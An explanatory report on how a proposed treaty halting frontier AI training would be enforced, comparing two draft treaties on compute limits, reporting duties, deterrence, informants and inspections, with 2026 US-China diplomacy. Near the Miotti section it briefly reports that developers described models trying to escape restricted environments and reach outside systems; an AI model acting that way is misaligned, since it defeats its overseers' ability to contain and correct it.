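# Reporting and enforcing violations of a treaty to halt AI research

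## What the treaty would forbid, and what states would owe each other

A treaty to halt AI research would commit states to stop training AI systems above a set scale, and to stop research that would make such systems more capable, until agreed conditions hold. Such a halt is usually called a moratorium. Its advocates worry mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, which they think nobody yet knows how to control. No such treaty exists, so any account of how states would police one has to rely on drafts, two of which give usable figures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers a short text that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis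 et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, proposes a longer treaty that the United States and China would lead.

Cheating matters because a halt that some developers evade may achieve very little. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would last a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. They also think the halt might have to last for decades. A treaty would therefore have to settle what happens when someone breaks the ban or when a state has never accepted it.

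### What the ban would cover

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Both drafts ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Below that limit, Miotti would have states regulate developers starting at 10^21 FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring starting at 10^22.

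The threshold is low enough to cover models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and roughly 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty's wording therefore determines whether people may keep using such models. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training but leave existing models in use. Miotti's ban extends to the "transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold, so on a plain reading a university that kept its copy of DeepSeek-R1 would be in violation on the day the treaty took effect. However, Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, and developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The university could argue that, under this definition, training the model took hardly any FLOP. A competent drafter could fix both problems, but a state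 can only owe other states action against violations that the text defines.

A cap on computation would not be enough by itself, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no approval, would match today's 10^24 run in a little over four years. A single invention can cause a faster drop. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving. Miotti proposes reviewing the threshold every year and lowering it. Scher and colleagues object that a falling threshold would eventually reach consumer computers, which nobody could acceptably monitor. They would ban restricted research, meaning work that would advance general AI capabilities or help someone defeat verification,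 but exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

The remaining prohibition concerns hardware. Miotti would have states declare the size and location of large concentrations of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would go further and forbid any cluster outside monitored facilities from exceeding the computing power of 16 H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is so low because even 16 H100s could pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, though they would need about four years to reach 10^24. These estimates assume that each chip runs at half its peak speed of about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. The rule also saves investigators some work, since they only have to find the chips, without establishing what the chips were computing.

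### Whom the treaty binds

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code on the subject, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. This report calls states that have accepted the moratorium parties and all others non-parties. The ban applies to companies and individuals only through the domestic laws that parties promise to pass.

A state is not automatically responsible for what private people do. The articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, attribute acts to a state if they are committed by its own organs or by private actors whom it instructs, directs or controls. A state that has promised to stop other private offenders usually owes reasonable care, or "due diligence". The International Court of Justice applied a similar standard in its 2007 judgment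 in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It held that a state with a duty to prevent harm must use all the means reasonably available to it, but has not breached that duty merely because the harm happened anyway. Drafters could write a stricter standard into a moratorium. If they don't, a government with honest, well-funded inspectors could be blameless even if a company fooled them.

A state that suffers a wrong may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement, taken to press the wrongdoer to comply. Under the Commission's articles, a countermeasure may not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. The injured state should normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Normally only the injured state may act, but the articles recognise a class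 of obligation whose breach radically changes the position of every other state to which it is owed. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. A moratorium on AI research would probably belong to that class, in which case every party could count itself as injured by a single secret project.

### Who owes what to whom

Under such a treaty, parties would take on four duties. They would report suspected violations to their own authorities and to a treaty agency, an international body that would also carry out inspections. They would cooperate, for instance by sharing evidence and admitting inspectors. They would punish offenders within their reach. And they would respond to states that defy the ban. For this last duty, Miotti would have parties take suspicions to the UN Security Council, while Scher and colleagues rely on pressure from the coalition, ranging from sanctions to physical disruption.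 Which duties fall to which party depends on who carried out the forbidden activity and where.

Suppose first that a company trains a forbidden model in its own country, which is a party to the treaty. The company has broken domestic law. Its government owes the other parties reasonable care, which means it must outlaw the act, make a serious effort to look for offenders, report any it finds, and prosecute them. The other parties owe the government help with evidence, and have a complaint against it only if it neglected one of its duties.

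The same company may do its training abroad. This is already easy, because a training job can be run remotely. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Chinese organisations have rented capacity in overseas data centres without buying the restricted hardware, and the US Commerce Department has brought in new rules against the practice. Under a moratorium, the state where the chips are located would have to take reasonable care to prevent violations on its territory. The company's home state could apply its criminal law to its own nationals abroad, but its police could not arrest them there, so neither state could do much without the other. Treaties on hijacking and torture deal with this by requiring a state that finds a suspect on its territory to either prosecute that person or extradite them to a state that will. A host state outside the treaty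 would have none of these duties, leaving only the home state's law over its own nationals.

When a party's own government runs the project, it does not matter whether the state took reasonable care, because the violation is its own act. It owes every other party a duty to end the project and make reparation for the injury. The state is unlikely to report itself, so the duties to report and respond pass to the other parties. The law of treaties lets parties suspend an agreement that another party has seriously breached, but suspending the moratorium would make matters worse, because a state that did so would be free to resume training and would restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop. The other parties would have to apply pressure in another field, such as trade or finance.

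A state that has not joined the treaty does not violate it by training a forbidden system. General international law still applies to that state, including the old rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm the rights of other states. It is doubtful that a training run breaks this rule before it has hurt anyone. If it does not, the parties cannot take countermeasures, and their legal position is weaker than in any other case. They may use only measures that are lawful anyway, such as refusing visas or withholding exports they never promised to supply. The parties' duties in this case are mostly to each other: to keep chips and expertise from the outsider, and to share what they learn about its projects. The UN Security Council could extend the ban to every UN member through a binding decision, provided none of its five permanent members vetoed it. Scher and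 colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring nearly every state into the treaty, which would make this case rare.

### When would the duties deter anyone?

The standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s, treats a would-be violator as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *s* the chance of punishment once someone has detected the violation, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain. Deterrence requires

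*d* × *s* × *P* > *G*.

If the chance of detection is 0.6 and the chance of punishment after detection is 0.5, the violator faces a 0.3 chance of being punished. To deter a violation, the penalty must then exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the gain. Halving either chance doubles this multiple to about 6.7. Deterrence therefore depends on both good satellites and honest informants to detect violations and governments willing to punish them.

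The formula assumes that the violator keeps the gain even when punished. If the authorities also seize the model and the chips, the violator keeps the gain only in the 70% of cases that go unpunished. This substantially reduces the penalty needed, to about 2.3 times the gain (0.7 divided by 0.3).

*G* is the difficult term because it depends on what a leader believes superintelligence would do. A leader who believes it would kill everyone sees no gain in building it and does not need to be deterred. One who believes it would obey its makers may expect lasting military and economic supremacy, and it is hard to name a penalty 3.3 times as large as that gain. The two drafts would forbid the same act to both leaders, but the penalties would have to deter the second.

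Deterrence also requires detection and response together to take less than the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden result after starting in earnest. A violator who finishes first may be beyond anyone's power to punish, which sends *s* towards zero whatever the treaty provides. Nobody knows how much computation the dangerous result would take, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose it takes 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the training threshold, and a government seizes a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s and runs them at half their peak speed. It would pass the threshold in under six hours and reach 10^27 FLOP in a little under eight months. If inspectors need three months to be sure and other governments then need six to agree on sanctions, the response comes too late. If hidden research has meanwhile made training three times more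 efficient, the eight months shrink to about eleven weeks.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their proposal. Dismantling existing chips and the factories that supply them might stretch breakout time to a decade or more. They chose instead to keep the chips running under monitoring so that people could go on using existing AI systems, and they accept that this would give less warning of a breakout.

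### Where things stood in December 2026

By December 2026, governments had put none of this into a treaty. The closest American equivalent is a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies. Mediafax reports in *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* that the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed at a later meeting to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. An independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord does not limit training or create duties between states.

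The United States and China have a channel for discussing AI. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, within their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), a report in Chinese state media. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, and the two sides agreed to set up a line for major AI incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

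The two governments then set 27 November for the next session, according to 聯合新聞網, but it is not clear from public reporting whether it took place. The incident line is the closest thing yet to a duty to report, though a weak one. Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models, but officials have not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

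Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to call for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Trump told the summit in the same city that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would fit either draft treaty. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat quoted by VOA, disagrees with him and wants lawmakers to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

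## Enforcement by national law and a UN-linked agency

One view is that each government should police its own territory, report its suspicions to an international body and leave measures against other states to the United Nations. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty takes this approach. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly relies on national measures and allows parties to take complaints to the Security Council.

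### Why governments might prefer it

The government of the country where a training run takes place has by far the best means of stopping it. Its police can get a warrant, question the staff and cut the power within hours, while a foreign government needs the host's permission to do any of this. Article IV of Miotti's draft would require parties to prepare emergency plans and test them regularly. They would have to show that they could halt a run before or immediately after it crossed the threshold, or shut off outside access to a dangerous model.

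Sceptics can point to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which generated sexualised deepfakes. According to an article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, each country responded on its own timetable and under its own laws, so Grok could keep producing the images for users elsewhere. The article attributes this to missing infrastructure rather than a lack of political will. Governments have no general channel for a fast joint response to harm from AI, only narrow ones such as the round-the-clock police network under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The comparison only partly holds for a moratorium, because each government may have to block a chatbot in its own country, but the government of the country where the chips are can stop a training run for everyone. Once somebody has copied the finished model abroad, however, governments again have to act country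 by country.

The plan also builds on duties that states may already have. International law applies to new technology without being rewritten. For example, another Just Security article notes that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on the use of force to all weapons. A Just Security piece on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, argues that states must take care when they let anyone develop or deploy such agents on their territory, and that they should try to prevent harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to other governments. This is the due diligence standard again, and it may not cover a training run that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

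Human rights law might reach further. The Freiburg law professor Silja Vöneky argues in a Sonntagsblatt interview, *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, that states must protect the right to life as well as refrain from violating it. She concludes that they must regulate massive risks even when the probability is low or unclear, which would cover a training run before it did any damage. However, a state owes its human rights duties mainly to people under its own jurisdiction, and a treaty would still have to set a limit such as 10^24 FLOP, because nobody can derive one from the right to life.

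Vöneky thinks that lawyers could write fairly watertight rules for almost any agreed goal and that only the political will is missing. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton argue that technology company leaders' own warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it.

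The main argument for taking measures against states through the UN is that it would guard against error and abuse. Suspicion of a secret project will often rest on intelligence that the accuser, often a rival, cannot publish. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. If accusations have to go through a common body, a government will find it harder to use the moratorium as a pretext. The Security Council has also bound states outside a treaty before. In 2004 it ordered every state to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, which is close to what a moratorium would need. The drawback is that the United States and China both hold a veto on the Council.

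### Would governments enforce it against their own companies?

National enforcement relies on governments wanting the ban to succeed at home. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the United States and China should want this, because mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both. If so, whether a treaty with weak penalties could work depends on how much either government would gain by racing while the other held back.

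Suppose, for illustration, that a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both countries at 1, and holding back alone at 0. It values racing alone less than mutual restraint because it might lose control of what it builds. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other side holding back, the expected value of restraint is 3*p*, and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections and honest reports can raise *p*, so in this case they could sustain the treaty without any threat of punishment.

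If the value of racing alone rises to 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than the 3*p* from halting, whatever the other side does. Reports alone would no longer help, and the parties would need penalties large enough to make racing worth less than halting. A treaty that relies on reporting therefore suits governments that fear superintelligence more than they want it.

The reports also have to be believable. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right, a government could raise *p* for its rival by opening its own companies to inspection.

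### Miotti's reporting duties

Under Article II(5) of Miotti's draft, each party would monitor AI development, report suspected projects to the Security Council and investigate credible threats. The threshold is lower for reporting than for investigating, because a government would have to report "any instances" in which it suspected an individual or group of developing or using highly dangerous AI, or of attempting to. A government that took this literally would send the Council unchecked tips, and the Council has no AI inspectors to sort them.

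The meaning of "highly dangerous" is less clear. Miotti's definition of dangerous systems covers human-level AI, superintelligence and anything else that poses severe security risks, but he puts the 10^24 FLOP ban in a separate paragraph. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a mediocre translation model would break the ban, but its government could call the model harmless and say that Article II(5) requires no report.

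Article VIII would cover this case, because it has parties report all suspected non-compliance, along with evidence of dangerous development and what they learn about dangerous capabilities. But Miotti does not say who would receive these reports. The omission matters most when the suspect is a government. Miotti names the Security Council as the recipient in Article II(5), but only for suspicions about "an individual or group", a phrase that does not naturally describe a government body such as a defence ministry.

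Article VIII would also create a hotline between national leaders for AI security threats, and a similar channel through which civilian developers would have to share evidence of dangerous work. The incident line that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is a much smaller version. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, argues that comprehensive rules could take years and that such emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground in the meantime. That seems right for accidents, which both sides usually want to hear about. Cheating is harder to report over the same line because the report is an accusation, and the caller may have to reveal a spy or an intercepted message to support it.

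### Declarations without an inspector

Article V would require parties to declare large concentrations of advanced chips to "relevant international authorities", which Miotti again does not name. He counts a chip as advanced if someone could use it to build a system above 10^21 FLOP. A single H100 at half its peak 16-bit speed would pass that figure in about 23 days, so almost any data-centre chip qualifies. The reach of the requirement therefore depends on how many chips make a "large" concentration, and Miotti gives no number. A drafter could specify one, as Scher and colleagues did when they chose a limit of 16 H100s.

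Miotti also wants the declarations to help inspectors find secret facilities. A list of declared sites can do this only if someone compares it with other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records, and then visits the places where the figures don't match. The parties would only recognise the need for a protocol for independent evaluators to make such visits, and promise to negotiate one in good faith.

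The treaty agency is also left to negotiation. Under Article VI it would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and study how to control very capable AI. It could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. This would give one organisation a great deal of expertise, but also let it judge its own research when deciding whether to end the ban.

Miotti sets no deadline for creating the agency. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of his models, shows how much the wording of such promises can matter. Its members without nuclear weapons had to begin negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of its entry into force and bring them into effect within eighteen months of starting. Many were late, but the deadlines made this obvious. On disarmament, the treaty's members promised only to negotiate in good faith, and more than fifty years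 later the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Miotti's clause on the agency reads much more like the disarmament promise.

Parties could inspect each other until the agency is set up. Vöneky, in the Sonntagsblatt interview, offers the Antarctic Treaty as a model because its members allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. The treaty has no inspectorate, so governments appoint their own observers, who may enter any station at any time. This would be harder to copy for data centres because, unlike Antarctic stations, which hold few secrets, they may hold a company's most valuable ones and also run military software.

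If inspectors and their hosts disagreed about the findings, Article XII would require the parties to consult and then settle the dispute by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose. No party could take another to court without its consent. Bosnia was able to sue Serbia over genocide because the Genocide Convention gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes between its parties. A moratorium could include a similar clause, though governments with secret projects would have good reason to resist it.

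### A violation abroad

To see the remaining gaps, suppose Canada and Malaysia have both joined Miotti's treaty, a Canadian company trains a forbidden model on rented chips in Malaysia, and an engineer in Toronto finds out.

Each government could plausibly leave the case to the other. Under Article XI, each party is responsible for regulating developers who work "under said State Party's jurisdiction", which could mean either country's. Miotti does not say which of them must act first, whether Canada must criminalize the conduct when its nationals do it abroad, or whether Malaysia must hand over evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, another treaty he draws on, at least requires parties to extend their criminal law to their own nationals abroad.

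Even if a prosecutor is willing to act, the penalty might be too small to deter the company. Miotti's draft asks for "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and lets each state set the penalty. If the company faces a 30% chance of punishment, a $10 million fine deters it only if it expects to gain less than $3 million from a violation. Vöneky suggests fines like those the European Commission imposes. She also wants rules on liability, since it is unclear whether the company, the state or both should pay when an AI model causes deaths in another country. Miotti's draft also leaves that question open.

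Miotti defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to a trusted international agency. The engineer would qualify if she contacted the authorities in Malaysia, but not if she went to the police in Toronto, even though Canada is the country best placed to protect her from her employer. Someone inside a government's own secret project is in a worse position, because they would qualify only by reporting to that government or to an agency that the parties may not have created yet. Drafters could fix this by protecting anyone who reports a suspected violation to any party.

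### Audits in place of a flat ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also relies on national bodies but would make the halt conditional. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Countries including Britain, Japan and Canada already have such institutes. An institute would presumably need authority under domestic law to order a company to stop.

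Scholefield and colleagues report three reasons why researchers want an international agreement. The hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation between countries. Harm from AI would cross borders. And governments that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up. National laws also apply at different compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if they are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which Miotti would ban training. A European regulator would need a new law before it could enforce his cap.

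A conditional treaty would change what investigators have to prove. Under a flat ban, they must show that a developer used more than a certain number of operations. Under the audit system, someone has to decide whether a model is too dangerous, and the review by Scholefield and colleagues shows that the tests for this are unreliable. Small changes in a prompt's wording can substantially alter a model's score, and Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Two institutes could disagree in good faith about the same results, and a government that wanted to protect a national champion could use the disagreement as an excuse.

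They also summarise an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests around results that would convince policymakers, for example a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could create a bioweapon. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil avoid part of the problem by requiring developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Developers would then have to wait while experts argue, whereas they could keep training if a regulator had to prove danger.

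Someone would still need to check the national regulators. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to their governments. This would expose a lax regulator even if no one had found a specific violation.

### Progress towards an agency

Governments have begun to discuss an international institution for AI. In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose one, according to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog. The post compares the need for such an institution to the need that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the summer of 2026, the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).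 A new UN scientific panel produced its first report for the meeting. Governments can debate at the dialogue, and the panel may give them some shared facts, but neither has the power to inspect data centres.

Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Under the plan, as summarised in Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, a binding treaty would come first, followed by national laws with audits and penalties, and an international body would carry out technical checks. Governments had not agreed such a treaty by December 2026.

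Miotti has become more urgent. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Time in September, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now and not wait for another "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe. Possible examples had emerged that July, when, Lee recalls, leading developers described models that had tried to escape restricted environments and reach outside systems.

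This urgency fits some parts of the 2023 draft better than others. A government could use national law to ban the training, publish a list of its large data centres and protect whistleblowers without waiting for other countries. An agency that checks other countries' declarations would take longer to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency came into being in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN. If an AI agency took as long, the parties would spend those years relying on each other's reports and what their own intelligence services could find out.

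## Enforcement by a coalition led by the United States and China

Under the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese intelligence services would do much of the checking for violations for as long as the ban lasted, and the two governments would jointly run the treaty's council. Any party could use force, as a last resort, to stop someone from building superintelligence.

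An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have created a more conventional international organisation. Scher and colleagues also presented a shorter version at a 2026 conference, which left out the treaty's articles but made essentially the same case for enforcing them.

### Why one violation would be too many

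The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving it. The world has survived these failures so far, but Scher and colleagues expect that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.

This belief explains most of the draft. If a project anywhere threatens everyone, enforcement has to reach countries that never signed. It also has to be quick, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. And it has to deter leaders who wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. To that end, Scher and colleagues want narrowly targeted airstrikes to be available if diplomacy fails.

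They don't claim that catastrophe is certain, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough to justify enforcement, because governments already regulate the nuclear industry strictly to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The case for bombing a data centre would be much weaker if a small country's first superintelligence were more likely to be a weapon that its makers could control, because the problem would then be more like ordinary nuclear proliferation.

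Investigators would not have to settle that question in each case, because Article II presumes that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without authorisation. The company in the last section with the mediocre translation model could go unreported under Miotti's draft, but here it would count as attempting to build superintelligence. The presumption avoids the arguments over unreliable safety tests that an audit system would face. It is also harsh, because it can lead to the use of force against a project that endangers nobody.

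An Executive Council would make the decisions, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. They could admit others, but would have to agree on every decision to act. The Council would appoint the head of the treaty agency, called the Coalition Technical Body in the draft, and either member could veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's head could immediately change the training thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can act faster.

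The draft relies first on denying hardware to non-parties. Parties would need the agency's permission to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and the agency would normally refuse. A country that joined could keep its chips and buy more, which would give countries a reason to join. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could stop this too. Article I also commits each party to assist, or at least not impede, other parties' "reasonable measures" against AI development in non-parties, so a reluctant government could comply by doing nothing.

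Taiwan needs separate treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would be unlikely to accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwanese facilities through an agreement that also involves the United States.

### What parties would have to report

Most reporting would be routine. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and send the agency a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Each party would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

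A party would also have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it started, and give the agency access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies was more lenient here, allowing the developer to go ahead if the agency did not respond or ask for more time within 30 days.

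Under Article IV(2)(g), a party that discovers an undeclared run above the designated thresholds, by whatever means, must report it to the agency and halt it. The run can resume only with the agency's approval. This is the draft's clearest duty to report a violation, but it has no deadline. It also seems to be written for runs in the discovering party's own territory. If French intelligence found a forbidden run in Vietnam, France could hardly halt it, so it would presumably only have to report what it knew.

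If the French found 500 undeclared chips before anyone had used them for training, Article IV would not apply. Vietnam would have broken the treaty by failing to declare the chips, but Article XI says only that another party "may" raise its concerns. France could keep quiet if it was negotiating a trade deal with Vietnam. Extending the duty in Article IV to undeclared clusters and banned research could fix this.

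Researchers may also make forbidden discoveries by accident. Someone working on a permitted medical model might find a way to train any model with a tenth of the computation. Under Article IX(1)(c), each party would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries and share the reports with the agency's research division. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive data. The draft does not expressly oblige researchers to report, so national law would have to require it.

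The larger problem is that a report explaining the new method would reach the two governments best equipped to use it. Article X(4) requires the agency to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, and every party would have a representative in the research division. It would be safer for the agency to receive only a description of the field and the likely saving, while the method stayed under seal in the country where the researcher found it.

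Article X encourages parties to help detect violations in non-parties but does not oblige them to. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because any state capable of such surveillance already has a strong reason to carry it out. That seems right for countries with spy satellites but less convincing for a small country with a busy port. Its shipping records might show that a non-party was importing chips, but its officials could decide to leave the checking to other countries.

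### Punishing companies and researchers

The agency would sort restricted research into two categories, "controlled" and "banned". Parties would monitor controlled research and let the agency review it, and would prohibit and prevent banned research. Article VIII(4) would also forbid them from helping with banned research, for example by funding, teaching or publishing it, or by providing chips.

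Scher and colleagues made this list long because companies can split their work between countries. An employer in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government would have to stop the part within its reach. The rules on training work similarly. If a Canadian company rented chips in Malaysia, as in the last section's example, Canada would be responsible for the company and Malaysia for the chips.

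Article IX(1)(b) requires each party to have a domestic agency that can penalise researchers and organisations for restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter it, but it may not be possible to meet both requirements. Suppose a start-up expects to make $50 million from a new training method and thinks it has a 30% chance of being punished. By the formula in the first section, only a penalty of more than about $167 million would deter it. Few start-ups could pay that, so deterrence would probably require prison sentences, which may be disproportionate if the violation is publishing a few pages of mathematics.

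The draft sets no minimum sentence, so a party could nominally comply with any penalties it described as sufficient. As precedent, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cited the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which disclosing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could carry the death penalty. Scher and colleagues cite the Act's fines and imprisonment, and mention treason only as an example of an offence that is sometimes punished more severely. Both versions suggest that states might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That would be awkward for the coalition's leaders, since neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court.

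The definition of the offence also changed. The book's draft restricted any change to the methods behind frontier models that made them more capable or efficient, along with all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November draft restricts only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it explicitly permits specialised work in fields such as medicine. This would spare many harmless projects but make prosecution harder. Prosecutors could show fairly easily that a method made training 5% cheaper, but they would now also have to persuade a court that the saving was a material advance towards superintelligence.

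To find offenders, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researchers' own governments could supervise the interviews. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Watching that many people seems feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers using ordinary computers might escape notice. They would therefore also consider incentives, citing a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

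The November version drops the earlier proposal to monitor researchers' "whereabouts", but it would still require a lot of surveillance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse it, but argue that the present race is more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also argue that narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse. Those safeguards would depend on courts and a press that could challenge the government, and several likely parties to the treaty, including China, don't have them.

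No article requires a party to extradite a suspect or prosecute one who has arrived from abroad. A researcher who fled after violating the ban could be safe in any country whose criminal law did not cover acts committed elsewhere.

### Informants, shared intelligence and inspections

The engineer in Toronto from the last section would be much safer under this draft than under Miotti's. Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation to the agency or to any party, so she could go to the Canadian police. It also covers public officials, suppliers and the informant's family. Her employer could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against her, and a government that punished her or let others do so would be committing a separate violation of the treaty.

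Parties would also have to offer informants and their families asylum or other humanitarian protection, and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues added these provisions because the nuclear inspection system has nothing comparable. National precedents include a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. States might have to amend or add to the Refugee Convention to make sure that reporting a violation qualified someone for asylum. The draft does not require parties to pay informants, and Scher and colleagues say that doing so could look like paying citizens to betray their country. Asylum would be most useful to people who could already travel, and a programmer on a closed military base might have no way to reach the border.

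The agency would have no spies of its own but would collect what governments chose to share, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did when it received intelligence about undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. Parties would use national technical means to watch each other, and would promise not to interfere with each other's surveillance or deliberately hide things from it. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union contained similar promises.

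Governments might share little with the agency. Intelligence services often share material on condition that the recipient gives it to nobody else, and Scher and colleagues recommend a similar practice for the agency's research division. But the agency must not withhold anything from the United States or China. India, for example, might reasonably prefer to tell only the United States about a suspicious site in Pakistan, because telling the agency would also mean telling China, Pakistan's closest military partner.

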